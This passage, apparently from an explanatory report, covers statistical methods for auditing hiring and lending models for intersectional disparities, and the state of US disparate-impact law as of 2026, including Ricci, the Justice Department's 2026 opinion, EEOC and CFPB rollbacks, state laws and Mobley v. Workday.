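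An auditor has to choose which subgroups to check. Even when billions are possible, the auditor should still check the four formed by two sexes and two racial groups, since this requires no more data than comparing by sex and by race separately. For longer lists of traits, a computer can search for the subgroup with the largest disparity instead of reporting on every one. Němeček and colleagues use such a search during training. Each time it finds a subgroup with too large a disparity, they add a limit for that subgroup, and they often need fewer than ten limits.

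This makes the computation manageable but does not supply missing data. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that their approach neglects subgroups too small to measure reliably. The plaintiff in *Moore* had the same problem, because the sample of Black women alone was too small to prove a disparate impact.

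## Measuring disparities across many subgroups

Comparing four subgroups of 100 applicants each, as in the earlier example, is easy. Suppose an employer instead records five traits, with 2, 5, 4, 2 and 3 categories. These combine into 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 240 subgroups, so 10,000 applicants would average about 42 per subgroup. If the employer's model selects 10 of the 40 people in one subgroup, the selection rate is 25% with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%.

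Real subgroups also vary greatly in size, so the smallest are much smaller than average. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each subgroup of a US census dataset. The smaller gender group had 9,216 people, the smallest subgroup by gender and nationality had 963, and the smallest by gender, nationality and race had 5.

With so many small subgroups, even a fair model will seem to treat some of them badly. Suppose the true selection rate is 40% in all 240 subgroups and each has 42 members. By chance alone, the model will typically select about 8 people (19%) in the subgroup with the lowest rate and about 26 (62%) in the one with the highest.

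### Ratios and size-weighted gaps

The worst-case ratio is the lowest selection rate of any subgroup divided by the highest. In the four-subgroup example, the model selects 20% of Black women and of white men, and 60% of Black men and of white women, so the ratio is 1/3. This measure counts a small subgroup as much as a large one, but chance easily distorts it. For the fair model with 240 subgroups, chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 0.31, slightly worse than the 1/3 in the four-subgroup example. The measure also ignores every subgroup between the two extremes.

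Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed a measure called subgroup fairness, which gives more weight to larger subgroups. A model satisfies it at level γ if, for every subgroup,

subgroup's share of all applicants × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

In the four-subgroup example, the overall selection rate is 40%. Black women make up a quarter of applicants and their selection rate is 20 percentage points lower, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Selecting Black women at the overall rate would mean selecting 20 more of them, or 5% of all applicants. Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positive rates, which a lender could use to compare how often it approves people who then default across subgroups.

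There are two reasons to discount small groups when measuring disparities. Estimates for such groups are unreliable, and no imperfect model can be fair to every group that someone might define, because a critic could always define a group as the people the model misclassified.

With a weighted gap, however, a model can treat a small minority very badly and still get a good score. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds et al., 2018) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority. The table shows how the weighted gap changes with the minority's size and compares it with ε, the paper's own measure.

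| Minority's share of applicants | Weighted gap | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |

### Differential fairness

The measure that Foulds and colleagues proposed is called differential fairness. It extends the idea behind the four-fifths rule to every pair of subgroups and every possible decision. A model is ε-differentially fair if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(decision | subgroup i) / P(decision | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε

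for all subgroups i and j. The smallest ε that works is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. In the four-subgroup example, the largest ratio of selection rates is 3 and the largest ratio of refusal rates is 80% / 40% = 2, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. If every subgroup had the same rates, ε would be 0. An impact ratio of exactly four-fifths corresponds to an ε of at least 0.22.

Because the definition also compares refusal rates, some disparities show up in ε but not in the impact ratio. The lender that approved 98% of men and 90% of women had an impact ratio of 0.92, but it refused women five times as often as men, so ε is ln 5, or 1.61.

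Foulds and colleagues proved that a limit on ε for the subgroups also holds for single-attribute groups. For example, women's selection rate is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and other subgroups of women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. A limit for single-attribute groups may not hold for the subgroups, since the four-subgroup example has equal rates by race and by sex but unequal rates across subgroups.

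In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), Gohar and Cheng note that differential fairness covers all groups regardless of size. This protects small minorities but makes the measure very sensitive to chance. If the model selects nobody from a subgroup of five, the ratio of another subgroup's selection rate to its own is infinite. Analysts can avoid this by adding α imaginary selections and α imaginary refusals to each subgroup, but the result then depends on α. If α is 1, the estimated selection rate for the subgroup of five is 1/7, or 14%. If α is 0.1, it is 0.1/5.2, or 2%. If the comparison is with a large subgroup whose rate is 40%, ε is 1.03 in the first case and 3.03 in the second. Němeček and colleagues warn that with many protected attributes, α largely determines the value of ε.

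Differential fairness also treats equal selection rates as the goal. Foulds and colleagues defend this goal by arguing that differences in recorded merit or risk often result from unfair social conditions. An employer could reply that its model should reflect applicants' present qualifications, whatever caused the differences.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a standard for the accuracy of scores. As Kearns and colleagues explain, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed it to extend calibration to a large collection of subgroups. Among the members of any of these subgroups who get a score of 0.7, for example, about 70% should have the predicted outcome.

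Suppose that, in the four-subgroup example, 50 people in each subgroup have a score of 0.5. Of these, 35 Black women, 35 white men, 15 Black men and 15 white women would do the job well. The score is calibrated by race and by sex, because 50 of the 100 people with that score in each racial group and each sex would do well. But it is not multicalibrated, because 70% of the Black women who score 0.5 would do well.

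Multicalibration protects subgroups whose members perform better than their scores predict. It does not require equal selection rates, so a multicalibrated model could still select Black women at a third of the rate of white women if Black women's recorded outcomes were worse. If prejudiced managers produced those records, the model would accurately predict only the managers' ratings. Calibration is also hard to check in small subgroups. Dividing a subgroup of 42 people into ten score bands leaves about four in each, too few to tell whether the scores are right.

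### Searching for the worst subgroup

A computer can calculate the selection rates of 240 subgroups almost instantly. Including broader groups, such as all women over 50, raises the number to only 1,079. But one of the census datasets that Němeček and colleagues used has 12 protected attributes, which form about 56 million subgroups. For measures that discount small subgroups, Kearns and colleagues point out that the data an auditor needs grows roughly with the number of attributes, not the number of subgroups, so the main obstacle is computing time.

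Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a prediction problem. Applied to selection rates, their method has three steps:

1. The auditor represents each decision as 1 or 0 and subtracts the overall selection rate. If that rate is 40%, each selected applicant gets 0.6 and each refused applicant gets −0.4.
2. The auditor trains a simple model to predict these numbers from protected attributes alone.
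3. The people with negative predictions form the suspected subgroup. The auditor adds up their actual numbers and divides by the total number of applicants.

For Black women in the four-subgroup example, the sum is 20 × 0.6 − 80 × 0.4 = −20. Dividing by 400 gives −0.05, which is their weighted gap with a minus sign because they are at a disadvantage. The auditor can look for favoured subgroups the same way, using positive predictions.

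How well the search works depends on the model in the second step. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find a sufficiently unfair subgroup, even among those defined by simple combinations of traits. In practice, they used linear regression, which is fast. But a regression on race and sex would find nothing in the four-subgroup example. The average number is zero for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the regression would predict zero for everyone. The auditor could add an input for being both Black and female, but would need to know in advance which combinations to add.

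Němeček and colleagues use integer optimisation, which can prove that a subgroup has the largest weighted gap. Each trait, such as "female" or "over 50", has a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the subgroup consists of everyone who has all the traits set to 1. A solver program searches for the values that produce the largest gap. It can rule out many subgroups at once by calculating that none of them could have a larger gap than the largest found so far.

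They also proved that the subgroup with the largest weighted gap is the one whose share of selected applicants differs most from its share of refused applicants. In the four-subgroup example, Black women make up 12.5% of those selected and 33.3% of those refused, a difference of 0.208. This equals the weighted gap of 0.05 divided by the product of the overall selection and refusal rates (0.4 × 0.6). Matilla and colleagues built this measure into their free toolkit, which describes the subgroup it finds with a readable rule. For an invented dataset, it returned "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18" with a value of 0.111, which does not mean that the subgroup's selection rate was 11 points below average.

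Němeček and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on samples of 50,000 people from five Californian census datasets, looking for disparities in the recorded outcomes rather than in a model's decisions. When subgroups were defined by lists of traits, the solver usually found the one with the largest disparity within ten minutes. Kearns and colleagues' method defines subgroups by a weighted sum of traits, which allows many more subgroups. When the solver searched these, it could not prove that it had found the largest disparity, but it consistently found larger ones than the regression did. An auditor who relied on the regression could therefore pass a model that fails the standard.

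Lists of traits are also easier to understand than weighted sums. In data on commuting times, the solver identified white women as the worst subgroup, while the version with weighted sums returned a formula with 18 weights. But the measure favours large groups such as white women, so a small subgroup in the same data may have had a much bigger gap. An auditor who wants to find such subgroups has to use a different measure and deal with more false alarms.

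### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor tests 240 subgroups at the 5% level and the model treats all of them equally, about 12 will show a significant disparity by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each subgroup then needs a p-value below 0.0002, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance. If the true selection rate is 40%, a subgroup of 42 people would need an observed gap of about 28 percentage points, up from 15 without the correction. The correction makes a single false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real disparities.

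The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is instead designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the subgroups it flags, on average. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / 240. The auditor then flags the subgroup in the last position where the p-value is below this limit, along with all those ranked before it. If the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.002, for example, it is below the limit of 0.0021, so the auditor flags at least ten subgroups. Bonferroni might flag only one or two of them.

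*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applied this correction to models trained without any fairness constraint. The tests compared true positive rates. The table shows averages over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | People in the test data | Subgroups tested | Significant disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | About 40,700 | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 27 |
| German credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 |

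The 27 disparities in the COMPAS data overlap because the tests included both broad and narrow groups. For example, a disparity for young people could appear again for young men and young Black men. The German result is weak evidence of fairness, because tests on 500 people spread over so many subgroups can detect only very large gaps.

Searching for the worst subgroup creates the same problem, even if the auditor calculates only one p-value, because the search in effect compares every subgroup. The auditor needs fresh data to check the result. One way to get it is to split the data in half, find the subgroup in one half and test it in the other. This leaves only one comparison to test, but each half has fewer people from small subgroups.

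### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points, regardless of group size. Ferrara (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, developed a test that adjusts to the amount of data. The auditor counts the people selected and refused inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses a standard confidence interval for the gap. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which by default initially assumes that all possible values of the four underlying proportions are equally likely. It updates this assumption with the counts, draws many plausible sets of proportions and calculates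 the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. In both cases, the test reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

On the COMPAS and census data, a 10-point limit flagged some small subgroups whose intervals for the gap included zero, and missed a smaller but statistically significant gap in a large group. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the new test gave the same answer every time. That answer could still be wrong, since a test with little data will usually find no disparity.

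Ferrara and colleagues calculated how much data their test needs. If a model refuses 30% of applicants overall, a subgroup of ten needs at least six refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses half, the same subgroup needs nine refusals. If it refuses 90%, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, to show a significant disadvantage. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten could therefore reject all 34 members of a subgroup without failing the test. With a Bonferroni correction for 240 subgroups, the minimum would be nearly 90 members.

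### Borrowing data from related groups

An auditor with few records of Black women may know a lot about how the model treats women and Black applicants. Foulds and colleagues use this information in a hierarchical logistic regression, which estimates the selection rates of all subgroups together. For each one,

log-odds of selection = baseline + effects of each trait + subgroup's own deviation

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the selection rate. The method assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. A subgroup with many records can have a large deviation, but one with few records will stay close to the value its traits predict.

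Foulds and colleagues tested the method by predicting how many people in each subgroup of the census data had high incomes. They measured accuracy by average log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. With all the training data, the hierarchical model scored −0.432 and the raw subgroup rates scored −0.437. With a tenth of the data, the scores were −0.438 and −0.458, so pooling helped more when data were scarce. On COMPAS, the hierarchical model's advantage was small with either amount of data. The researchers had merged racial groups with very few members into "other". Merging makes estimates more stable, but the audit then can't measure disparities for each of those groups separately.

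Pooling can also hide discrimination that affects only one subgroup. If the regression has no term for the subgroup's own deviation, it will estimate a 40% selection rate for all four subgroups in the earlier example, however much data it has. Adding the term solves this only if the subgroup is large enough. A simpler form of pooling makes this easy to see:

pooled estimate = w × subgroup's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + λ)

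Here n is the number of people in the subgroup and λ controls the strength of the pooling. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups, but it also works for selection rates. The table shows the estimates for Black women if λ is 40, the model selects 20% of them and the overall selection rate is 40%.

| Black women in the data | Selected | Weight on their own rate (w) | Pooled estimate |
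|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 400 | 80 | 0.91 | 22% |

With ten Black women, the pooled estimate is 90% of the overall rate and the disparity looks minor. This is sensible if most subgroups have similar rates, because a low rate among ten people is then probably due to chance. But if the model penalises Black women in particular, as Crenshaw argued employers can, pooling will hide the penalty. Auditors should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. Foulds and colleagues also recommend reporting the uncertainty of each estimate and combining several statistical models, since their estimates can differ.

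### Bounds from single-attribute data

Sometimes an auditor has selection rates by race and by sex, but no data for subgroups that combine them. Molina and Loiseau, cited by Ferrara and colleagues, used such rates to derive bounds on intersectional unfairness that hold with high probability. Simple arithmetic gives bounds that are certain, but often too wide to be useful. For example, if Black women are a share q of all women, their selection rate cannot exceed women's overall rate divided by q.

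Suppose half the women are Black. If the model selects 5% of women, it selects at most 10% of Black women. If it selects 40% of women, as in the four-subgroup example, the limit is 80%. If it selects 40% but only a quarter of the women are Black, the calculation gives 160%, so any selection rate for Black women is possible. The bounds are weakest for small subgroups, where auditors most need them.

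### When the data cannot tell

As with the small employer's impact ratio, an interval that includes zero may only mean that there is too little data. If a subgroup's interval runs from 45 points below everyone else's selection rate to 5 points above it, the auditor should report that the data are inconclusive rather than "no violation found".

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for the gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a model selects 8 of 40 people in a subgroup and exactly 40% of everyone else, the gap is 20 points, the interval runs from about 8 to 32 points, and the excess is 8. If it selects 2 of 10 people in the subgroup, the gap is still 20 points, but the interval includes zero, so the excess is zero.

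The paper used this idea in training, so that the model mainly corrects disparities that chance is unlikely to explain. When the researchers removed this safeguard on the German credit data and applied a strong fairness penalty, the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as for a model that gives everyone a 50% probability. The model had lost nearly all its predictive value by correcting gaps that may have been noise. But with the safeguard, training does little to reduce a real disparity in a subgroup too small to provide clear evidence.

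An auditor can estimate in advance how much data they need to detect a disparity. If a subgroup's selection rate is 30% and everyone else's is 40%, the auditor needs about 180 members of the subgroup for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 490 with a Bonferroni correction for 240 subgroups. Testing all 240 that thoroughly would take well over 100,000 applicants, even if they were evenly spread across the subgroups. Smaller employers can more realistically choose a few subgroups before looking at the results and combine several years of decisions. They can also run paired tests, which can include as many fictitious résumés for a rare subgroup as the auditor needs, though these tests do not measure disparate impact.

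## Whether unequal results alone can make a model unlawful

A large disparity does not by itself establish whether a model is unlawful, even when there is enough data to rule out chance. Suppose an employer's model selects 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50. The model does not use race, and nobody chose its inputs or label to exclude anyone. A disparate-treatment claim would probably fail, so a rejected applicant can win only if the law also covers unequal results.

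Under Title VII, unequal results alone have never been enough to make a model unlawful. The employer can defend the model by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which is the second of the three steps that grew out of *Griggs*. The dispute is over whether an employer is liable if it cannot show this, or refuses a less discriminatory alternative, but did not intend to discriminate. The Trump administration holds that such an employer should be liable only if the circumstances suggest hidden intent. The text of the 1991 statute and several Supreme Court decisions support liability even without intent.

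### Ricci and the pressure to count by race

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams sued the city, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled five to four in their favor.

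The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven's unequal pass rates alone were not a strong basis. The exams were job-related, and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative.

Justice Scalia agreed but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether disparate-impact law is itself constitutional. The Constitution bars the federal government from discriminating by race, and Scalia argued that it therefore also bars Congress from making employers discriminate by race. He argued that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers judge policies by their racial outcomes.

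The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) develops this argument. The office, a part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded on June 9, 2026 that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional. The commission's chair had asked for its opinion. It argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who wants to avoid liability has to keep monitoring results by race. The 1978 Guidelines required validation only for procedures with an adverse impact, but an employer often cannot know whether there is one until it has compared the groups. The office also objected to the burden of validation, since a study of whether a test predicts performance had 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

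This argument is especially strong for models. A developer can retrain a model or move its threshold in an afternoon, whereas New Haven could not easily rewrite its exam after seeing who had passed. An employer that only wanted to stay out of court could keep adjusting its model until the impact ratio reached 0.80, whether or not the model became better at finding good workers.

It is less clear how often employers do this. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci*, but the firefighters won that case because Title VII already prohibited what the city had done. The office replies that the incentive remains even when the resulting decision is illegal. That is true, but the same incentive also encourages employers to check whether their tests measure anything useful.

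### The Justice Department's three limits

The office did not conclude that disparate-impact claims under Title VII must end. It set out three limits and considered all of them necessary to keep the statute constitutional:

1. Business necessity is a low bar. The employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible link to the job can lead to liability.
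2. The applicant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts to support this from the start of the case.
3. The applicant must prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

These limits draw on a suggestion in Scalia's concurrence that disparate impact could survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. If an employer refuses an alternative that has no drawbacks, it is more likely that the employer wants to exclude the group. The office also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

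*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this reading. The office lists high school graduation requirements among presumptively job-related practices, although the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The office argues that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests pointed to at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

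The 1991 statute is also a difficulty for a presumption of job-relatedness, which comes close to restoring a rule that Congress rejected. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court had made workers prove that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed this, and the employer must now "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related, which the statute defines as both producing evidence and meeting the burden of persuasion.

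The statute also requires courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel took its "equally effective" standard partly from *Wards Cove* itself, but a court might still accept it because four justices had used similar words a year earlier. The office defends its overall reading with the principle that courts should avoid an interpretation that raises serious constitutional doubts if another is fairly possible. Its argument therefore depends on whether the words Congress chose in 1991 can fairly be read in a way that avoids those doubts.

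### The case for liability for effects

Supporters point out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and that the Supreme Court has considered the constitutional worry and kept the doctrine. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit complained that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It reasoned that the Act's wording refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and that the doctrine can reach unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility.

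Both sides cite this decision. The Court warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions and might lead to quotas. It therefore required "robust causality" and allowed defendants to explain the valid interests behind their policies. But it did not require proof of intent. It also said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that awareness of race does not by itself make such efforts unlawful. The nonprofit eventually lost in the trial court because it could not show that a specific policy had caused the disparity, so the existing causation requirement can defeat a claim built mainly on statistics.

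The case for considering effects is stronger when a model makes the decisions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that most AI systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate, and that their designs are often company secrets or too complex to understand. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, a rejected applicant may have no claim over a penalty that nobody intended the model to impose, even after proving that the penalty exists and serves no purpose.

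In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as a protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds. Burrows says the law holds a résumé-scoring system to the same standard as any older test, which is whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, an employer with a well-validated model has little to fear. Opponents reply that validation is expensive and that an employer may still lose in court over whether its study was good enough.

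In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts, New York, California and 11 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which maintains that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. It describes the doctrine as covering unjustified harm, and accepts that the needs of a particular business may justify unequal results in hiring. The guidance creates no new obligations for companies. It sets out how the 14 attorneys general read existing law, and courts are as free to disagree with them as with the Justice Department.

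### A model that predicts well but excludes a group

The table applies each view to the employer whose model selects 50% of white and 25% of Black applicants, assuming the applicant has shown that the model caused the disparity. The last column describes a law that covers only intentional discrimination, which is how the CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

| Situation | Three-step test as courts have usually applied it | Justice Department's reading | Intent only |
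|---|---|---|---|
| A sound study shows that scores predict job performance, and nobody knows of a better model | Employer wins | Employer wins | Employer wins |
| Nobody has checked whether scores predict performance | Employer probably loses | Employer wins if a link to the job is plausible | Employer wins |
| The employer refuses a model that is equally accurate and cheap but has less disparate impact | Employer loses | Employer loses if the applicant can prove all of this | Employer wins unless it refused in order to exclude |
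| The employer refuses a model that has less disparate impact but is slightly less accurate | Unsettled | Employer wins | Employer wins |

If a model predicts performance and nothing better is available, all three approaches allow it, however many people from one group it excludes. The approaches differ most over models that nobody has validated and alternatives that have some drawback.

The usual test and the Justice Department's reading also differ over what it means to predict well. If a model accurately predicts the ratings given by prejudiced managers, the applicant can argue under the usual test that the ratings do not measure performance, and the employer has to persuade the court that they do. Under the Justice Department's reading, a model trained on performance ratings has at least a plausible link to the job, so the applicant would probably need evidence that the employer knew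 of the prejudice.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This creates a problem for employers that compare several models. If an employer rejects an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, others may infer that it wants to exclude Black applicants. If it adopts the model for its racial effects, it risks a claim by white applicants who lose out. The office does not explain how an employer should choose.

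*Ricci* partly supports the employer, because the Court said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By the same reasoning, comparing alternative models before any applicant gets a score is safer than replacing a model after seeing who it rejected. The employer is in a stronger position still if it can show another reason for its choice, such as removing an input that does not predict performance within either group.

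### What has changed, and for whom

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In the order's words, quoted by the Justice Department, the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Neither the order nor the June 2026 opinion, which agencies treat as binding, can repeal a statute or bind courts, states or private plaintiffs.

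The EEOC has retreated furthest from disparate impact enforcement. DCI Consulting reports that on September 30, 2025, the agency stopped investigating cases based solely on disparate impact. It has also taken down its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring algorithms, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026, it withdrew its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

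On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind the selection guidelines and the four-fifths rule. It also voted that day to end the annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers, which it had collected since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that companies have misused the figures to favour some groups and that the agency can still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, warned that discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports covered the people a company employed, not those its model rejected, so investigators could use them to decide where to look but not to calculate a model's selection rates.

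An applicant can still sue under Title VII, but has to fund the case and gather the evidence without a federal investigation.

The change goes further in lending, because the CFPB amended a binding regulation when it removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. The argument for the change is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but lacks a phrase about effects like the one the Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. The argument against it is that the earlier rules cited legislative history showing that Congress wanted an effects test modelled on *Griggs*. The National Urban League is challenging the rule in a pending suit in Massachusetts. Even if the suit succeeds, a lender that relied on the rule in the meantime may have a defence, since the Act protects conduct that follows an official rule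 in good faith, including a rule that a court later invalidates.

On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department also published a rule removing disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel cites this rule. Private individuals had been unable to sue under such regulations since 2001, so the department gave up a power that only the government had.

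The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems in July 2026. An executive order of December 2025 had asked the agency to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs conflict with federal law on deception. State Attorneys General (2026) responded in August. A policy statement would describe how the FTC interprets the law but would not create a new federal ban on adjusting a model.

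The table shows where claims based on effects stand under the main US laws.

| Law | Does it cover effects? | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, on employment | Yes, by statute since 1991 | Applicants and workers can sue, but the EEOC no longer investigates claims based only on effects |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, though courts disagree about job applicants | As for Title VII |
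| Fair Housing Act, including home loans | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | Private plaintiffs can sue whatever federal agencies decide |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not under the current federal rules | Private plaintiffs can still argue that the statute does |
| Title VI, on federally funded programmes | Only through agencies' regulations, and the Justice Department has removed its own | Federal agencies only |
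| State civil rights laws | Depends on the state | State officials and, in many states, private plaintiffs |

States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed rules that cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and places open to the public, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*. JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* adds that they apply to online screening systems and to facial analysis software in hiring. Under the rules, a practice that serves a legitimate interest can still be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same objective. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one.

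Some states have not followed the change in federal credit rules. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a trade association of lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability in lending, but that a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York reminded lenders that its fair lending law still applies. A company that lends in several states may therefore need to keep testing its model's results, even though the federal rules no longer give it a reason to.

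The federal government has also tried to influence what states enforce. On March 16, 2026, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued the federal housing department. According to the National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026), they allege that the department unlawfully threatened to withhold funds from state and local agencies that enforce protections beyond those in the Fair Housing Act.

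### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education or health care. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination expressly included unlawful differential impact as well as treatment. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Those organisations also had to assess a system's impact, tell people about its role in a decision, and offer those it harmed a chance to correct their data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

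Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI Act with reservations, writing that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. The Supreme Court had already done the same for employment tests in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), so this was less of a departure than Polis suggested. The larger change was requiring companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

The law was to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. The executive order of December 2025 then singled it out, suggesting that its ban on differential impact might force models to produce false results. A narrower law is due to replace it in January 2027. The replacement cannot reduce anyone's rights under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, because a state cannot narrow federal law.

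### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known attempt to apply disparate-impact law to an AI hiring system is a suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every application failed. Four other people over 40 say they sent hundreds of applications and were turned down almost every time.

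These accounts do not by themselves show discrimination. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to a job, about 13% of people who sent 100 would get no job. The plaintiffs need to show that Workday's tools lowered a protected group's chances.

The court dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it. In April 2024, before the change of administration, the EEOC filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable under federal law, as described in Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). That July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of the case continue. The court accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of employers that delegate tasks such as rejecting applicants to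 its tools. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the federal case has since depended on disparate impact.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. People must opt in to join a collective action, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Judge Rita Lin found that the proposed members had enough in common because all had allegedly faced the same system. When Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out candidates, she pointed to its own description of a tool that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

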